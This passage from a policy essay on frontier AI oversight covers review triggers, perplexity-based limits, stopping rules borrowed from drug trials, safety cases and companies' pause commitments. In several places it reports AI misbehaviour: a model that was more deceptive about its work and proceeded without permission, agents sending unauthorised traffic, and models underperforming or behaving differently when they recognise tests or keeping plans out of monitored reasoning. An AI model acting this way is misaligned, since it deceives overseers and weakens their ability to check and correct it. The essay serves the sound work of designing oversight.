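A company also can't assume that *D* will stay the same. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed rests on internal data, which its researchers worked with from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Their baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement behind the estimate, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's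 combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used for training) had not caused the change. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with great uncertainty. The index might exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

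The finding still matters for setting a review interval. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

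If capability grows twice as fast, *D* halves and the overshoot factor is squared. With an 89-day doubling time, the factor rises from 5.3 to about 28 on the half-yearly schedule, and from 1.4 to 2 on the monthly one. Simply halving METR's 89 days would be wrong, because the time horizon and Anthropic's index are different measures. But the comparison shows that errors in *D* affect the overshoot much less when reviews are frequent.

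The estimates also rose as METR and Anthropic included newer models. According to Mowshowitz, the report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the report on Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. A few weeks later, METR added models that Anthropic had not released and got 1.9. A company that estimates *D* from its public models may therefore be using an outdated figure that is too slow.

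### Calendar, compute and capability triggers

A company can schedule reviews by date, by the amount of training, or by what the model can do.

| Trigger | A review starts when | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A set number of days has passed | Changes that nobody is measuring, such as new uses | The interval stays the same when progress speeds up |
| Compute | Training has used a set multiple of the earlier amount | Long runs, in which the team can count compute as it goes | Better methods can improve a model without more compute |
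| Capability | A test score reaches the warning level | Dangers for which a good test exists | Somebody has to be running the right test |

Anthropic has tried all three. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute". It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing, so a method that gets the same result from half the chips doubles the effective compute of a run that uses all of them.

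The 2024 rewrite lengthened the calendar interval to six months. According to *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out another if either had happened. The post objects to "routinely" and asks for a firm maximum of six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the rewrite replied that the objection made no sense to them. The objection to the wording seems fair to me, because the real interval is six months plus the time until somebody checks.

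With a 30-day stop and an 89-day doubling time, moving from three months between reviews to six raises the largest overshoot from a factor of 2.6 to 5.3. Progress looked slower in 2024. METR's longer record, going back to 2019, gives a doubling time of about seven months, and at that pace half-yearly reviews risk an overshoot of only about a factor of two. The same rule became much weaker as progress sped up.

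A trigger based on effective compute partly corrects for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At that rate, a rule requiring a review after every fourfold gain would trigger one about every 230 days. If the rate of progress doubled, to an 81-fold gain in a year, the same rule would trigger a review about every 115 days.

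The difficulty is that the company has to estimate its own algorithmic progress. Raw compute is easier to count, but a trigger based on it can miss a major model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A rule that required a review only after a fourfold increase in pretraining compute would not have triggered one for GPT-5.

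Anthropic's current policy combines scheduled reports with capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal models the company thinks pose significant extra risk. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps the reports. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

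The policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company "observes or expects" AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second condition, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will speed up further if the trend continues.

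Events in 2026 tested the second route. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

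METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. If capability doubles every 122 days, it grows by a factor of about 1.9 in 113 days. Anthropic did not have to wait for METR before acting, but a gate that depended on such an outside review would need to include the delay in *L*.

Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces the change through successive versions of the company's share prospectus. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred", and in early November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

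The word "expect" is valuable here because it lets the company act on a forecast, much as a warning level does, instead of waiting for benchmark scores, which arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check this forecast, since Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. The company also said it was still "evaluating the implications", whereas a trigger for a gate would have required a decision from someone with the power to hold the work.

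A separate warning level would also have avoided an argument over whether 1.97 counts as two. With a warning level of 1.5, for example, reviewers could have started work while the exact figure was still in dispute. Anthropic suggests something similar in the policy, where "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" could trigger less demanding measures.

The three triggers are best used together. A company might review a model after 30 days, after a set increase in effective compute, or when the model reaches a warning level, whichever comes first.

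### Log-perplexity and the proposal for common limits

Capability tests go out of date, and they can mislead when a model has just finished pretraining. Measuring how well a model predicts text avoids both problems. On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should track this measure and agree on limits based partly on it.

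A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions, and a model that was certain and right every time would score 0.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column below converts the scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

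| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, which Pachocki cannot name |

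Pachocki wants developers to set limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The commitment would work like a stop with a restart condition. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

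He acknowledges four difficulties. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out advances after pretraining, such as reasoning, which greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, since some text is impossible to predict. Near that floor, a small fall in perplexity could accompany a large gain in ability, so equal falls in perplexity would not mean equal increases in risk.

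Companies' results are hard to compare partly because they use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of −ln *p* over all the tokens) of 800. If one company's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, they report losses of 0.80 and 0.64 per token. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company, although neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment was not hard. Davidmanheim objects that a good-faith proposal should not leave rivals to explain why they need one.

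Deliberate gaming of a perplexity limit is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on normal text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but a subtler one might look like an ordinary research decision, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. To catch that, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train a copy of the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

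The most serious objection to a perplexity trigger is that models also improve after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. A perplexity trigger would have missed most of that progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build better models despite the limit.

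They also worry about what happens when a limit ends. If companies keep finding better training methods but do not use them, a company that breaks the limit could catch up very quickly, and a thief could use the same discoveries elsewhere. They still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and the industry could improve the standard later.

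For now, perplexity looks more useful for reviews within one company than as a limit on all companies. A single company can keep the tokenizer and test data fixed, and its pretraining team can score any checkpoint. A new low in perplexity could trigger a review during the run, with other tests covering reinforcement learning and tools.

### Sudden jumps

OpenAI's experience with mathematics shows a more basic weakness in the overshoot calculation. Pachocki writes that the company had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, breakthroughs came one after another.

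The formula works only if capability grows smoothly enough to have a doubling time. A model that solves no open problems scores zero, and doubling zero gives zero. If the next model solves twenty, it reaches a warning level of four and a threshold of twenty on the same day. When the score is already above zero, a jump multiplies the overshoot. With monthly reviews and an 89-day doubling time, a single fourfold jump gives a total overshoot of 5.6, slightly worse than half-yearly reviews with smooth growth.

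Researchers disagree about how predictable such changes are. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law could describe how accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises with the training budget. They kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed. This finding can help predict progress on skills that already have a benchmark, but not on skills that nobody has tested.

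Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell a jump from a fast trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic's Mythos might be an acceleration, especially on tasks a model carries out by itself. But he warned that it was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

Better scoring can make some apparent jumps show up as gradual change. A test that counts only finished proofs will show no improvement while a model gets steadily better at the individual steps, so testers should record partial progress too. Some jumps will remain, so every substantially new model needs its own review before internal deployment, even if the last review was a week ago. Shortening the interval between scheduled reviews is not enough. Such jumps are also a reason to set a minimum testing period, such as Anthropic's 14-day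 wait.

### Time to build and time to check

All these triggers depend on reviewers being able to finish one review before the next is due. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that AI developers publish two "clocks", one showing how long systems take to build and the other how long they take to check. The paper argues that building systems faster than anyone can check them is a choice, not an inevitable result of the limits of science. A single company could start publishing these figures without revealing what its models can do or agreeing to slow down.

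Anthropic's three recent unreleased models finished training about one or two months apart, while METR's assessment took 11 weeks. This is only a rough comparison, because METR was studying the company's rate of progress rather than checking one model for release. But if each model had needed an 11-week check, the checks would have fallen behind the pace of training.

These delays add up. If a developer finishes a model every 45 days and one team needs 75 days to check each one, the second model waits 30 days for its check to begin and the fifth waits 120. Hiring a second team would clear the queue, but the findings on one model could still arrive too late to change the design of the next.

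A company could also shorten its time to check by checking less, so alongside the clocks it should publish the number of unresolved findings it carries into the next model. Suppose testers find that a model hides its mistakes, and the company has not fixed this when the model starts writing training tasks for its successor. The finding should go on the successor's list of unresolved findings, and before the next gate the team should either resolve it or get a named person to accept the risk in writing.

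The list should give each finding's severity and age rather than only a count. Global News reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems with the help of its pretraining delay, but that total does not show how many were serious. Age should be counted from the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's engineers, for example, saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If serious findings are accumulating from one model to the next, reviewers have grounds to hold the next training run even if they cannot predict what the new model will be able to do.

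## Write the criteria for going on, holding and stopping

Reviewers who meet on time still need to know which results should make them refuse. If they decide this only after seeing the results, they will have a finished model in front of them and colleagues waiting to use it, which makes bad results easy to explain away. Medical researchers face the same temptation in drug trials, so they write stopping rules before the first patient enrols.

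### Stopping rules in clinical trials

In a large drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a control arm, which usually gets a placebo. Patients join over months or years, so the results build up slowly. An independent data and safety monitoring board, typically made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome, examines the results at intervals. The doctors who run the trial normally don't see these interim results. The board's rules state in advance how big a difference between the arms would justify ending the trial early.

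Such rules have to allow for chance. Suppose a drug has no effect. If the board looks at the data once, and acts on any difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it runs a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it looks five times, at evenly spaced points, and stops at the first such difference, the risk rises to about 14%. With ten looks, the risk is about 19%. Five independent tests would give a risk of 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The risk from five looks is lower because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

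The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a correction in 1979. Let *Z* be the difference between the arms divided by its standard error. At look *k* of *K* planned looks, the board stops only if *Z*, in either direction, is at least

*C* × √(*K*/*k*)

For five looks and an overall false-alarm risk of 5%, *C* is 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data | *Z* needed to stop | How often chance alone gives this much at a single look |
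|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A difference of 2.5 standard errors would end the trial at the fourth look but not at the second. The board limits the total chance of a false alarm to 5% and allows almost none of that at the early looks, when a few unlucky patients can produce a big difference.

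### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, American doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this assumption. Doctors first tried each patient on up to three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients entered the main trial only if one of the drugs suppressed their extra beats. Half then stayed on that drug, and half got a placebo.

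The investigators had planned to test only for benefit, since hardly anyone expected harm, but the monitoring board also set a boundary for harm. In April 1989, when patients had been in the main trial for an average of ten months, the board recommended ending the use of encainide and flecainide, and the institute did so. The investigators published these figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August.

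| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs had done what doctors prescribed them for, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on placebo. A doctor treating a few of these patients could hardly have noticed the difference, because some heart patients die without the drugs too. Moricizine went on to a second trial, which ended in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not on it.

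### What AI reviewers can't copy

The CAST board could compare deaths among patients on the drugs with deaths among those on a placebo. AI reviewers have no control arm, because a developer can't give a model to a random half of the world and compare the results with the other half. The nearest substitute is a comparison with the previous model. OpenAI made that comparison before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. The comparison showed a decline, but it would miss a fault that both models share. Ten models in a row could also pass if each was only slightly worse than the last, so reviewers need a fixed standard too.

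Often there is no agreed outcome measure either. People disagree about what would count as losing control of a model, whereas they agree on what counts as a death. Reviewers also want to act before any loss of control has happened, so they have to use test scores as a proxy for the harm, much as the suppression of irregular heartbeats was used as a proxy for survival. A model could improve on every safety test and still be more dangerous than its predecessor.

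O'Brien–Fleming boundaries would also be a poor choice for tests of danger, because they make early stopping very hard. That suits a drug trial, where a false alarm can deprive patients of a useful treatment. A false alarm about an AI model usually delays the project by a few weeks, while a missed danger may cause irreversible harm. A weak early sign should therefore be enough to hold the project and run more tests, though reviewers can ask for stronger evidence before they end it.

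Repeated testing makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. A team whose model fails a safety test will want to adjust something and try again. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the team may take five fresh tests and present the best result, the model's chance of passing rises to about 23%. The criteria should set the number of attempts a team gets, and reviewers should see every run, including the ones the team abandoned.

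### Paired indicators

Most company frameworks began with capability thresholds, which mark when a developer should worry but don't specify how much protection is enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing every criterion as a pair of indicators. A *key risk indicator* measures something that makes harm more likely, usually a capability. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a stated level, and if it can't, development goes on hold until it does.

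A third quantity, the *risk tolerance*, connects the two. It is the most harm a company, or preferably a regulator, will accept, and is best expressed as a probability and a severity. American aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example for AI. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it at level 3 of a published security scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

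Any two of these quantities determine the third. Suppose experts estimate that a model at the threshold would, without safeguards, create a 10% yearly chance of such an attack. To reduce that chance to 1%, the safeguards have to prevent 90% of the risk. If a stronger model would create a 20% chance, they have to prevent 95% to reach the same 1%. A company that keeps the same safeguards while its models improve is therefore accepting more risk, even if it never decided to.

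The 10% is by far the weakest number here. Campos and colleagues would estimate it by breaking an attack into steps and asking experts how much a model would help with each, but they concede that linking a test score to an amount of risk this way is still hard. Even a rough estimate is somewhat useful, because other people can see and dispute it. Without one, a company sets its risk tolerance through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't tell how much risk it has accepted.

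Companies have made much more progress on the risk side of the pair than on the safeguard side. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past a model's refusals may succeed. A perplexity limit has the same gap if nobody has defined its safeguard milestone.

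### One complete criterion

The criterion below is invented. It covers internal deployment, and specifically whether staff outside the training team may use a new model with tools.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Risk measure | The share of 50 private hacking exercises that the model completes, with ten attempts at each and the tools that staff would give it |
| Threshold | 60% |
| Margin | The safeguard requirement applies from 40% |
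| Required safeguard | No escape from the sandbox (the sealed-off computers on which the model runs) in 300 varied attempts |
| Evidence | Results from two separate teams on the exact version under review, no more than 30 days old, with a log of every run |
| If evidence is missing | Hold. Staff get no access, and the training team switches off the tools on copies that are already running |

A model that scores below 40% gets a go. A model that scores 40% or more gets a go only if the sandbox passes. If the sandbox fails and the score is at least 40% but below 60%, the reviewers redirect the project, and the team repairs the sandbox and comes back. If the sandbox fails and the score is 60% or more, the reviewers stop the deployment.

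The 20-point margin covers both measurement noise and improvement before the next review. A model that completes 23 of the 50 exercises scores 46%, but with so few exercises the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to just under 60%. Noise therefore accounts for 14 of the 20 points. The other six may well be too few to cover improvement in a model that is still training. A company could reduce the allowance for noise by writing more exercises and calculate the allowance for improvement from the time between reviews.

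The test uses 300 attempts because a sandbox that the model could escape once in every hundred attempts would pass only about 5% of the time. But a sandbox that failed once in a thousand attempts would pass 74% of the time, and would probably fail within the first thousand jobs. A company that expects to run millions of jobs needs a much harder test, or a second barrier.

I expect the last row of the table to matter most in practice, because evidence is often late. OpenAI has adopted a similar default for alerts during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also extended this rule to all use of its Astra model with tools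 once it judged that the model *may* have critical hacking skills. Waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker rules until the tests were finished.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes British government guidance that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. This is a good check on the wording of any criterion. Critics had pointed out that the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", in an early OpenAI framework, failed it because reasonable people could disagree about what counts as meaningful. A criterion such as "completes 30 of the 50 exercises" passes, but it is easier to game, because a team can train its model on similar exercises or steer it away from them. The exercises therefore have to stay private.

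### Safety cases

Under a threshold, work continues unless a test shows danger, so even a well-worded threshold won't stop work over a danger that nobody thought to test for. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, who must argue that the model is safe enough. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). If the team can't make the argument, the model doesn't advance, even if it has passed every test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this requirement to development as well as deployment.

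According to Stelling and colleagues, the argument for a frontier model usually takes one of three forms: the model is unable to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried, or the model is unlikely to try. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it no longer holds once a model is capable enough. The third is the hardest to support, and Campos and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown a method that could give high assurance of it for a large language model.

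A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, as Anthropic's *safety cases* notes. The company published only sketches, and said that a finished case should be a clear argument that others can check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. In practice, the team breaks its main claim into smaller ones that somebody can test. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that began assessing OpenAI in November 2026, is checking four such claims, listed by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

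- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not tried it during internal use.
- If the model did reason about it, monitors would notice.

The fourth claim supports the second and third, because a test or a usage log is reassuring only if bad behaviour would show up in it. If reviewers lose confidence in the monitors, they can see at once which other claims to reopen, which they could not tell from a list of test scores.

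In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier RL run. It described a true safety case as "an aspirational north star", because AI models become more complex with each new level of capability and are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the guidelines. The case must cover how the team trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors the run. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the case, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, any of whom can reject it. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security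 flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on the case.

The dissent is probably the most useful part. Teams write safety cases for conclusions they already want, and a long, well-organized document can make a weak argument look strong. A reviewer who has only a few days to read it benefits greatly if a colleague has spent the same time arguing against it. The pause rule is nearly as useful, because it sets a condition under which the approval lapses.

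The September guidelines covered only RL, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment and from there to outside users. Both posts are OpenAI's own description of its procedures, and neither shows how often a safety case has failed.

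Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they list known problems one by one. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That would make a good criterion, since blocked attempts happen before any harm does and are far more common than successful ones. He also quotes Sean Heelan, who objects more bluntly that OpenAI starts from the position that its training must go ahead and that it will try to minimise incidents. Heelan would instead allow training only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Few teams could meet a literal guarantee, but Heelan has identified that a safety case, unlike a list of precautions, must be able to fail.

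Thresholds and safety cases work better together than alone. Pistillo recommends that companies make safety cases at set milestones, choose safeguards based partly on how much confidence each case deserves, and revise policies as they learn. If a model scores well below a threshold, a one-page argument that it can't cause the relevant harm may be enough.

### When the tests are wrong

Both approaches depend on tests, and tests for dangerous abilities mostly err by understating what a model can do. If a model completes a hacking exercise, it has the skill unless it saw the answer in training, but if it fails, it may lack the skill or the testers may not have got its best work out of it. Testers call the effort to get a model's best work *elicitation*, which includes giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions, enough time and many attempts.

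The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will probably fail a test that allows only one. Its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 40% with ten independent attempts and 92% with fifty, which an attacker can easily make. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to try as hard as a real attacker would, and to estimate the most the model can do rather than its typical performance. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it does this, and gave five of the twelve companies they assessed zero.

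Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. They may follow rules more carefully than they would in ordinary use, or do worse than they can on a task that would reveal a dangerous skill. Better elicitation helps less here, because the model's own behavior distorts the result. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines suggest tracking how often a model recognizes that it is in a test and setting levels of recognition that block progress. If the model recognizes too many of the tests, a low score no longer counts as evidence, and the default for missing evidence applies.

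Reviewers can partly check for this by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. This only works if training hasn't taught the model to hide such thoughts, so the September guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning. Records of ordinary work are also useful because the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested, but most of those records don't exist until after internal deployment.

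### Three reviews with one blind spot

A natural response to unreliable tests is to have more of them. Suppose that each of three reviews misses 20% of dangerous models. If the reviews are independent, a dangerous model gets past all three with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

That would be very good for three mediocre reviews. But now suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model has a fault that none of the three can detect, and that the reviews are independent otherwise. The probability becomes

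0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%

The small chance of a shared blind spot makes the combined miss rate seven times as high. A fourth review of the same kind would lower it only to about 5.2%, while halving the chance of a shared blind spot would lower it to 3.3%. A company with money for one more review should therefore spend it on a different method.

The 5% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for any company, but teams can easily end up with the same blind spots. Three teams may all use the same exercises, rely on the same AI model to grade the answers, or trust the written reasoning of the model they are testing. They may also all test a version that differs from the one staff will use. OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Its reviewers should ask which layers would fail together if, for example, a model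 learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

A criterion can guard against this by requiring different kinds of evidence. For the invented criterion above, one team might run the exercises, another might study the training data for tasks that reward breaking out, and outside specialists might examine the model's internal workings. Each method has faults, but the three are less likely to share the same one.

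### How companies' criteria for pausing scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted mainly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100%, with 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps. Scorers were meant to give more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

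The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 50% on the criterion for having a clear policy to put development on hold when it couldn't meet its own safeguard requirements.

| Company | Score | The commitment | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | To halt further development at critical thresholds | Doesn't cover withdrawing a released model |
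| Anthropic | 50% | To pause the training of more capable models, and to withdraw a model as a last resort | Vaguer about deployment |
| Meta | 50% | To stop development if mitigations fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | 50% | That it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | Applies only to risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |
| Eight others | 25% or less | Mostly unclear or not binding | |

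It's hard to see why xAI's "may" scores as high as OpenAI's commitment to halt, since the method is meant to mark such wording down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between scores are a matter of judgment. They also measured the twelve companies against a framework that SaferAI had proposed, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of one of them, G42. They read only published documents, so a company could score badly despite having good private rules, or score well while breaking its promises.

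The general pattern doesn't depend on such details. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they make go and no-go decisions, which was their best result on decision-making. So most of them had written down who decides and by what process, but not which result would require that person to say no. METR's count that month was more favourable, with eight of the same twelve frameworks giving conditions for halting development. That is partly because METR recorded whether a condition existed, while SaferAI graded how firm it was.

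Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, so that version would presumably score lower on this criterion.

### Start with imperfect criteria and revise them

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues for starting before the science improves, even with low scores like these. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk because they study a limited set of accidents in existing machines. The worst AI risks involve future models, so there are no past accidents to count, and solid answers may come only once a dangerous model exists. In other industries, good risk management took decades to develop.

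He therefore recommends that companies treat criteria like an early software product, publishing a rough version, using it, finding out what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually answers them. He also considers delaying AI development until risk management matures, or letting it run without restrictions until then, but finds neither realistic.

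The argument is sound within limits, because even a rough rule can stop a project. The invented 60% threshold might turn out to be 20 points too high, but a company that had used it for a year would have test results, a log of disputes and some idea of whether to raise or lower it.

But companies can also use revision to loosen their criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind changed a threshold for AI research from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" to "substantially accelerating" between two versions of its framework. It also changed a statement that it would update its safety cases to one that it "may" do so. They found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its commitment to pause, so outsiders could at least judge its reasons.

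A company can follow Karnofsky's advice and still limit this danger by controlling when a change takes effect. It can tighten a criterion at any time. If it loosens one, it should publish the reason and apply the new wording only from the next model, so that a team that has just failed a gate can't pass by rewriting the criterion.

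## Decide who can stop the work, inside and outside the company

Good criteria are of little use unless somebody can put a project on hold when colleagues want to continue. By December 2025 most frontier developers had written down who makes their go and no-go decisions. At OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive makes them, alone or with others, and also has to raise money and keep up with competitors. Testers and engineers are more likely to notice a danger first, but often they can only report it.

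### Advising, delaying, vetoing and halting

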